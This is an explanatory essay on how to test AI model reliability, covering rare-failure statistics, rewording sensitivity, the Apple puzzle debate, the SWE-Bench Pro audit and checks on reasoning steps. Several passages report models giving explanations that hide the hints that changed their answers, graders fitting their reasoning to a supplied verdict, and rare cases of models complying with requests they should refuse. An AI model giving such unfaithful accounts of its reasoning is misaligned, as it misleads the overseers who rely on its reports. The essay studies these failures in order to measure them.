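Suppose a model processes 1,000 test invoices without a mistake. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely may get through 1,000 invoices by luck. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

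p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Errors this would allow in 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An examiner therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the examiner needs about 47,000 trials. The approximation is poor when *n* is very small, but a short run of correct answers is still weak evidence of reliability. Opper described the five models that gave ten right answers out of ten as reliable, yet a model that gets the car-wash question wrong a quarter of the time would still score ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts.

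Small failure rates add up over the steps of a task, as they do over the tokens of a memorised solution. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. To have a 90% chance, it needs an error rate of about 0.1% per step. An agent can do better if it notices and repairs its mistakes.

All these figures assume independent trials, and several common shortcuts break that assumption. Running one invoice 30,000 times shows only how reliably the model handles that invoice, and with the temperature at zero, the runs may be nearly identical. If a test contains many invoices from the same supplier, a layout that confuses the model will cause failures on all of them.

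Survey statisticians allow for such groups by working out how many independent trials a sample is worth:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of items in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 30,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, with 100 invoices each. If ρ is 0.1, the invoices are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 300 trials, and the bound is 1%. The examiner can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because there is no way to see whether failures cluster by supplier, so the cautious choice is to count suppliers instead of invoices.

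An agent can also complete more tasks without error if its errors tend to come in bunches. More than 37% of its 100-step tasks will then be error-free, although the ones that go wrong will contain several errors.

Even a perfect result applies only to the setup that was tested. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when given a short instruction to reason in a structured way. By the rule of three, its failure rate should have been below 3%. The researchers then placed the same instruction inside two longer prompts like those companies use in their products. The model was right in 6 of 20 trials with one and in none of 20 with the other. A bookkeeper should therefore test the whole system that will process the invoices, with its real instructions, and repeat the test when the developer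 updates the model.

### The same question in other words

Real users rarely phrase a question exactly as a benchmark does. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning. They also switched off the random choice of tokens, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

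Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. But for up to 23% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. The grades differed on 23% of the questions for one small Qwen model tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its accuracy was exactly the same whether the researchers graded the original wording or took a majority vote across wordings, because about as many answers improved as got worse.

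Some of the changes behind the 23% figure for a leading model were between a wrong answer and no answer, because factual answers could also receive the grade "not attempted". The figure therefore overstates how often the model's answers flip between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the same Qwen model got only about 1% of the questions right, but its grade changed on 22% of them. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which is no worse than the original error.

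The models were also old for a study published in mid-2026. The 13 were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, two Llama models with 8 billion weights, and seven Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. GPT-4.1's results changed on only 3% of the GSM8K word problems, and within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and those that reasoned at length were more stable. Some of that 3% may come from faulty rewordings, since people who checked a sample agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in only 92% to 98% of cases.

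The best newer evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who gave agents five rewordings of each task. Sensitivity to wording varied considerably between models, and the latest ones generally did slightly better. However, their measure, accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, stays at 1 when gains and losses cancel, as they did for the small Qwen model. There is therefore still little data on how often rewording an individual question changes the newest models' answers. An examiner can measure this by writing five versions of each item and reporting the share of items that the model gets right in all five, alongside its average accuracy.

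### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Thirty thousand clean trials take a lot of work, especially if an expert has to mark each one. An examiner can save effort by searching for inputs that make the model fail. The attack on KataGo worked this way, and one training run exposed a weakness that millions of ordinary games had not revealed. A successful search proves that a failure exists, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The inputs it finds may be so strange that no user would type them, and if it finds nothing, the examiner may have looked in the wrong place.

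Importance sampling uses a search for failures to estimate how often they occur. The examiner samples from a process that produces failures much more often than normal, then corrects for the oversampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to search for inputs that lead small language models to a rare output. It gave better estimates than a method that extrapolated from the numbers the model computes just before it chooses a token, and both methods did better than random sampling.

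Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the idea to the answers instead of the inputs. They were interested in requests that a model should refuse and nearly always does. For each of five open models, they altered the internal activity to create a version that complied more often, and sampled answers from that version. The estimated failure rate of the original model is

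(1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

where *k* is the number of sampled answers, and h(x_i) is 1 if answer *i* is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The probabilities p(x_i) and q(x_i) are those that the original and the altered model give to that answer. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled answers are failures, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model. The estimate is then 100/500 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to establish a rate that low.

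The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The method works only if the altered model can produce every kind of failure that the original can, because a kind that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the estimate. It also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise failures. A failure rate measured for one wording may not hold for another, since harmless rewordings sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude.

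Researchers have since tried to remove some of these requirements. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift the sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are far too low to measure by random sampling.

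An examiner can also extrapolate from the worst items in a test, even if the model has not yet failed any of them. A model that gets an item wrong once in a hundred runs will probably pass a single trial, but that item is still more worrying than one it gets wrong once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability, *p*, that a model fails each item in a test. They then use the ten highest values to forecast how high *p* will be for the worst item in a much larger set.

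Their forecast relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods. Each time the number of items grows tenfold, −ln *p* for the worst item shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 invoices has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by that factor, it will be 3.1 for the worst of 10,000 invoices, a chance of about 5%, and 2.0 for the worst of 100,000, a chance of about 13%.

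Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which the models should refuse. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but random sampling would have given no forecast for failures that never appeared in the test.

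The method assumes that future items come from the same source as the test items, and that the test is large enough for its worst items to show the pattern. With only ten values to fit, one unusual item can change the forecast a lot. The first assumption fails if someone is looking for weaknesses. A fraudster who discovers that a certain layout makes the model overlook a duplicate invoice will send invoices with that layout every week, which could not have been predicted from a sample of last year's honest invoices.

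### What one absurd error proves

A single absurd error refutes the claim that a model never makes such errors, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because people who have the ability also make mistakes. More than a quarter of the people in the car-wash poll chose to walk, and hardly any of them can have believed they could wash a car they had left at home.

Suppose someone is 90% confident that a model has ordinary common sense, and then sees it fail the car-wash question. If a system with common sense fails 28.5% of the time, like the people in the poll, and a system without it fails 90% of the time (an invented figure), the odds rule lowers the odds from 9 to about 2.9, and the confidence to 74%. But most of the 53 models failed on all ten runs, which is harder to dismiss as a momentary lapse. Errors that spread on social media are also a selected sample, because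 people rarely share sensible answers. Repeated trials are needed to tell whether a failure shown in a screenshot is common.

Wunderlich compares GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, with the average person, who was right 71.5% of the time. The human figure is an average over people, while GPT-5's is an average over runs of the same model. A person who has realised that the car must come along will very probably give the same answer if asked again the next day. GPT-5 realised this in one run and wrote about fuel efficiency in another, so one correct answer from it was weaker evidence that it would answer correctly again than one correct answer from a person.

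The main advantage of human errors is that examiners understand them better. They would expect careless answers when someone chooses hurriedly between two buttons. An employer can predict where a competent bookkeeper is likely to make mistakes, such as with similar account numbers late on a Friday, and check there. Before February 2026, probably nobody would have predicted that a model capable of advanced mathematics would tell someone who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

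This advantage has limits. The survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, lists many biases that models share with people, such as relying too much on the first number they see or being swayed by how a question is framed. An examiner can predict those errors from ordinary psychology. Machine errors also become more predictable once someone studies them, as when the car-wash case led to the tyre question. Failures that nobody has studied yet remain hard to predict.

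A model's own confidence might give some warning of failure. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task, and found that stated confidence matched the average success rate better in recent models than in older ones. But confidence can help identify failures only if it is lower on the tasks that fail. Recent models' confidence separated successes from failures better on the customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of research and web-browsing tasks, where some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones.

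Having a second person check the work helps catch human lapses because two people seldom make the same slip. If two independent checkers each miss 1% of errors, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. A second model offers much less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Forty-two of the 53 models, from many different companies, made the same mistake of recommending walking to the car wash. Before relying on one model to check another, the bookkeeper should give both the same invoices and count how often they make the same mistake.

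## Telling a missing ability from a faulty test

A faulty test can hide an ability that a model has. Suppose a model reads an invoice correctly and gives the total as "£1,200", but the bookkeeper's scoring program accepts only "1200.00". The program marks this wrong, and if the model writes every total this way, it scores zero. A leaked test can have the opposite effect and suggest an ability that the model lacks.

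Psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy once a cloth covers it. He concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers have argued that babies know this well before nine months, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an article based on a 2025 conference talk, applies the distinction to AI. Mitchell's group found that models did badly on grid puzzles shown as images, but sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it for unrelated reasons, such as getting the grid's size wrong.

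The distinction between a missing ability and a faulty test is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that a model has an ability despite failing the test. To test that claim, the examiner has to name what kept the model from showing the ability, remove it and see whether the model then succeeds.

| What can hide an ability | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The model writes "£1,200" and the program expects "1200.00" | Read a sample of the wrong answers |
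| Output limit | The model runs out of tokens before the last line of a long invoice | Count the answers that stop without finishing |
| Tokenisation | The model miscopies a long account number, which it receives in chunks of several digits | Put spaces between the digits and try again |
| Missing instructions | Nobody told the model that the firm records delivery charges separately | Give the same instructions to a new employee |
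| Wrong scoring key | The person who prepared the answers misread a date | Recheck items on which several good models give the same "wrong" answer |

These obstacles can matter a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of setup was worth about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known argument over whether a test hid an ability began in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles:

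- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. They move forward by sliding, or by jumping over a checker of the other colour.
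- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given layout.

The researchers chose puzzles because they could increase their size without changing the rules and check every move with a program. They gave each model 25 attempts at each size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

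Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but worse on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero, starting at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Close to that point, the models also began writing less reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of tokens left. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

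### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. The most damaging objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. A three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across under these rules, so the scoring program had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Apple's revised paper keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs and adds that most models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

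Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Apple's team has since dropped the larger sizes. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures there. Lawsen suggests that models also stop before reaching the limit, and cites one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would produce a correct but incomplete list. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, well before the end of the solution.

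Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. This is poor evidence of reasoning, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could recall one. Apple's researchers disallowed tools for a similar reason. They compare their test to a maths exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

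The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took Apple's side. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he called Lawsen's reply an "error-ridden joke" and pointed out that Lawsen had admitted as much. Lawsen did have to correct some of the calculations, but the objection about impossible puzzles is still right, even if the reply was meant as a joke.

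Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, also argued that people who fail at such puzzles often do so for lack of memory, but that this does not explain failures by models with gigabytes of it. This is only partly fair. A model can look back at every move it has written, but Apple's answer format listed only the moves, not where the disks stood after each one. Someone playing with a real set can see the disks, while the model has to work out their positions from a growing list or keep track of them in its reasoning.

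### A sudden collapse from a steady error rate

A simpler explanation for the collapse, which neither side emphasised, is that small error rates compound over the moves of a puzzle, as they do over an agent's steps. If a model gets each move right with probability *p* and can't take back a mistake, it solves a puzzle of *L* moves with probability p^L. The table shows what this means for the Tower of Hanoi.

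| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with ten, which takes 1,023. Its accuracy can therefore collapse on larger puzzles even if its error rate per move stays the same, so the collapse doesn't by itself show that the model stops reasoning at a certain size. If the models already knew the method and had trouble carrying it out, that would also explain why being given the method didn't help.

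But a steady error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. In River Crossing it usually went wrong by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

*LEAD* (2026) describes a better way to find out what goes wrong. The researchers give the model the best strategy and have it write down its next move and the resulting position. This shows whether the model chose a bad move or carried out a good one wrongly. In another version, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. If it does this reliably but fails at the whole puzzle, it struggles with the length of the task rather than with the rules.

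### What later tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around eight disks. This is further evidence against the output limit as the main cause, although resuming partway through a solution may be harder than continuing one's own list. Two copies of the model working together did even worse, having trouble from four disks onwards and often going back and forth through legal moves without making progress.

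Results on River Crossing were very different once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two steps then work for everyone else. With a boat for three, this method is impossible, and the model did worst with four and five pairs. A larger puzzle isn't necessarily harder, so examiners shouldn't use the number of moves as the only measure of difficulty.

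Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again report that accuracy drops sharply once puzzles pass a certain size. They interpret this as a sign of pattern matching because they assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually. But the paper also gives the formula p^L for the Tower of Hanoi, which predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. The scoring program would also accept some illegal moves in Checker Jumping, because it checks that a piece jumps over another piece but not that the two are different colours.

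The models of 2025 made mistakes when they carried out long, exact procedures without running a program, and better test conditions didn't remove all of them. This weakness is a good reason for a bookkeeper to have a model use a program to add up a thousand lines, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't reason. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies, so someone would have to run the puzzles again to find out how they do.

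### Asking about grammar, or measuring it

Linguists had a similar argument about grammar. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues asked 80 people and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation whether sentences were grammatically correct. The people did better, especially at spotting ungrammatical ones. The models tended to answer yes to everything, and often gave a different answer when asked again.

Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion without asking the models any questions. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to paired sentences differing in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The models nearly always gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In later work, Hu and Frank argued that answering a question about grammar requires other abilities besides grammar, which can hide smaller models'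 grammatical ability. Mitchell cites this as an example of competence without performance.

Dentella's side objected that people had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to rate the good sentence in a pair above the bad one. For a fairer comparison, they calculated each sentence's surprisal and looked for the cut-off that best separated good sentences from bad ones. Surprisal is the loss used in contamination checks, summed over the tokens instead of averaged. Even the best cut-off classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly for two of the original models, about the same as when the models were asked directly. Thirteen newer open models scored between 55% and 61%.

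Requiring a single surprisal cut-off to separate correct sentences from faulty ones seems too strict, because even a model that always preferred the correct version of a sentence would fail. Each word adds to a sentence's total surprisal, and rare words add more, so a long, correct sentence about zoology will usually have a higher total than a short, faulty one about cats. Comparing two versions of the same sentence removes these differences, which is why Hu and colleagues used pairs. But Dentella and colleagues are right that people don't need a second sentence for comparison, and that preferring one wording isn't the same as judging the other wrong.

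Scoring was also a problem. Hu and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which did better than the people. Models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for not correct, but some continued the sentence instead. Hu and colleagues left out one such reply and counted another as right because it ended in a C. When Dentella and colleagues marked all such replies wrong, people again outscored the two older models, but not the newer ones. By then the test sentences had been online for some time, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

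A model's probabilities are better evidence of what it has picked up from text, while direct questions are better evidence of how well it would correct essays. Neither result is enough to conclude that models are, or are not, "good at language".

### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

When OpenAI gave up the faulty SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In eight months, the best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that the replacement had even more faulty tasks.

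An automated filter first checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests and studied the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

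Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably guess, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Any of these faults can make a model fail even if it did good work. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

The published figures show errors in both directions. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, yet a model scoring 80.3% passes about 587, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with misleading or incomplete instructions or overly strict tests. With the agents' lower count, the minimum is 26. To pass such a task, a model has to work out the missing requirement from the surrounding code, guess it or remember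 the original repair.

Rechecking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, so it is better to recheck a random sample of passes too. OpenAI's reviewers didn't closely examine the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30%.

### Fair comparisons with people

Researchers who study animals and babies have long had to test subjects that can't follow ordinary instructions. Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow their methods, especially their habit of looking for other explanations of a result.

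The most famous example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine, since he could perform even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then added control conditions, versions of a test that remove one possible explanation at a time. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Someone who asks a model "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers gives it the same kind of help.

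Control conditions can be faulty too. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When the team moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows might have made it hard to see that the climber was trying to get up the hill. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell argues that AI research has too little of this back and forth.

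Three rules follow for anyone comparing models with people:

1. Give both the same instructions and the same practice. If the people see two worked examples, the model should see them as well. This can change the result completely, as when 16 examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%.
2. Include control conditions for both. In one of Mitchell's own studies, people and GPT models solved analogies between strings of letters, first with the normal alphabet and then with a reordered one. The people did about as well as before and the models did much worse, so the new alphabet can't simply have made the problems harder for everyone.
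3. Don't demand of a model what people couldn't do. Apple's researchers had no human results for their puzzles. Few people could write out 255 moves without a mistake, a set of disks or a chance to correct themselves, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason.

The third rule applies only to claims about reasoning or intelligence. A firm that needs 255 correct steps in a row can still reject a model that fails at them, even if the firm's staff would fail too.

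### People match patterns too

When a model gets one version of a question right and another wrong, critics often say that it only matches patterns. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether people are inconsistent in the same way. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with a word missing and two options to fill the gap. The people were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

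In one story, Ali turns on a stove with soup on it, and both people and models correctly answered that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, many people and models still chose "warmer". Small changes that shouldn't matter had large effects. When the story had coffee on the table, 79% of the people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

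A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw a question again, and wrote down reasons for them, so the errors weren't just careless slips. The models also did poorly on many of the same questions. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching, which usually works well because the details of a situation matter. They argue that people would also fail the standard critics use to say that models don't really reason.

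Defenders of the traditional view hold that people understand causes abstractly but don't always use that understanding, because their time, memory and effort are limited. Someone who gets the stew question wrong can see the mistake once it is pointed out. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their study can't rule this view out. By switching off parts of a model, they found that the parts sensitive to a story's details did more to make the model's answers resemble people's than the parts sensitive to the story's structure, but they couldn't run the same test on people.

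The stew question may also be a faulty test itself. People normally mention a stove because it matters to the story, and stew is usually on one, so a reader who answers "warmer" may be making a sensible guess about what the writer meant. Mitchell's altered alphabets are evidence of a missing ability, because people coped with a change that defeated the models, although those models are now old. The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study were also less like people, because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

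The study does weaken the common argument that inconsistent answers show a model lacks an ability. They show this only if people who have the ability answer consistently under the same conditions.

### Is it the model or the test?

Before blaming a failure on the model, an examiner can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Read at least 20 wrong answers in full, and set aside any that are right but in an unexpected form, or that stop before the end.
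2. Run the scoring program on answers known to be right, written in several ways, and on some known to be wrong.
3. Have a competent person solve the failed items using only what the model received. If the person can't, repair the items or remove them.
4. In long tasks, find the first mistake. If it comes well before the output limit, the limit isn't to blame.
5. Test the same ability in another way, such as in shorter steps or with a calculator, and make sure that the new version doesn't give the answer away.
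6. If the claim is about how models compare with people, test people under the same conditions.

If the model still fails after all of these steps, the cause is very probably the model rather than the test. If the failure disappears at step 5, the model has at least part of the ability, and the bookkeeper should use the version of the task that works.

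## Checking how an answer was produced

Even if a model passes a sound test made of new questions, we may not know which method it used. Suppose the bookkeeper's model adds £36 and £59 and gets £95. It may have remembered the sum, used a shortcut that works for most sums, or followed a method that works for any two numbers. More questions can narrow this down. For instance, if the model also adds random ten-digit numbers correctly, it can't have remembered all those sums. But a question separates two methods only if they give different answers to it. A shortcut that gives the same answers as the general method throughout the test will get the same score, even though it could get a later invoice wrong.

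Further evidence has to come from how the model produced its answers. Users can often read the steps a model writes before it answers. Researchers who have the weights can measure what happens inside the model while it computes. If they also have the training corpus, they can estimate which documents influenced an answer most.

### Marking the steps as well as the answer

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a model's written steps for validity and faithfulness. The steps are valid if each one is correct, and faithful if the model relied on them to reach its answer. A program can check validity in arithmetic or formal proofs, but in other areas, a person has to read the steps.

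In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. For each of the 237 solutions, they recorded whether the final answer was right and, separately, which step first contained a false claim. They didn't count abandoned approaches or omitted proofs as errors.

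Of the models' 154 right answers, 24 (16%) came with a false step. That figure is rough, because people find it hard to agree on errors in long derivations. Physicists marked most of the solutions, and two AI models marked all of them, including some that one of the two had written. When the physicists and the AI markers both found an error, they named the same step only about half the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

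Examiners who lack expert markers may want to use another model as a grader. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as graders, with and without the correct final answer. Having the correct answer increased the share of solutions with wrong final answers that the graders flagged by 30 percentage points. It gave no clear help when a solution reached the right answer through a false step. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer labelled as correct, seven of the graders flagged 58 percentage points more of the faultless solutions, usually blaming a particular step in the middle. The graders were evidently checking the final answer first and then looking for errors in the reasoning to fit that verdict, so it is better to have steps marked without the answer key.

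Marking the steps of a solution can also show when a model relied on memory. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, reports that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer. In some of these, the model used a fact from memory instead of the text, and the fact happened to be right. Similarly, a model that fills in a supplier's usual tax rate instead of reading it from the invoice will be right only until the rate changes.

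### Whether the steps decided the answer

A model may give a correct argument for its answer without having used that argument to reach it. The usual test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B, and see whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. A faithful explanation would. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models six kinds of hint on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier researchers had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

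Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that the models suppress them. A simpler explanation is that final answers are much shorter and leave most things out. An examiner should read the full reasoning if the developer provides it, but even the full reasoning may not show that the model recalled the answer. A remembered answer could work like a hint that nobody else can see, and the model might write a plausible derivation that ends in it.

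Changing a step in the model's reasoning tests more directly whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took solutions that had led to right answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. With Google's small Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on the puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks but relies on it for hard ones.

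The first half of that conclusion is too strong. A bookkeeper who sees a wrong subtotal in a colleague's notes may use the right one without mentioning it, but this doesn't show that the bookkeeper doesn't rely on their own notes. Models also differ widely in how much their answers depend on single steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on GSM8K a step was necessary to the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but less than 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4.

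Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of steps without altering any. They had small Qwen models continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and calculated

importance of a step = P(same final answer | steps up to and including it) − P(same final answer | steps before it)

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two remarks look equally important on the page, but the first made no difference. The second led the model to use the wrong sign in a point's position, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. Models that Du and colleagues used as judges picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. Even a judge trained for the job did poorly on solutions that reached the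 correct answer.

Du and colleagues also found that a model allowed to reason at length more often had a high chance of success from the first step. They infer that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", but this doesn't follow. Each of the 50 continuations includes all the remaining reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer by reasoning would also have a high chance of success at the start. Similarly, a step can score zero because it is useless or because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway.

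Long reasoning does not rule out recall either. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Flash often wrote down related facts before answering a question about an obscure fact. These helped it recall the answer, and they still helped when the researchers switched reasoning off and supplied the list themselves. The steps in such a case may all be true, but they help the model remember the answer rather than work it out. Written reasoning is a good place to look for mistakes, and an answer that appears suddenly without any working is a warning sign. A derivation that looks sound is much weaker evidence that the model used the method it describes.

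### Tracing an answer to its training documents

A developer could measure what a document contributed to an answer by removing it from the corpus, training the model again and comparing the results. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the effect with an influence function:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

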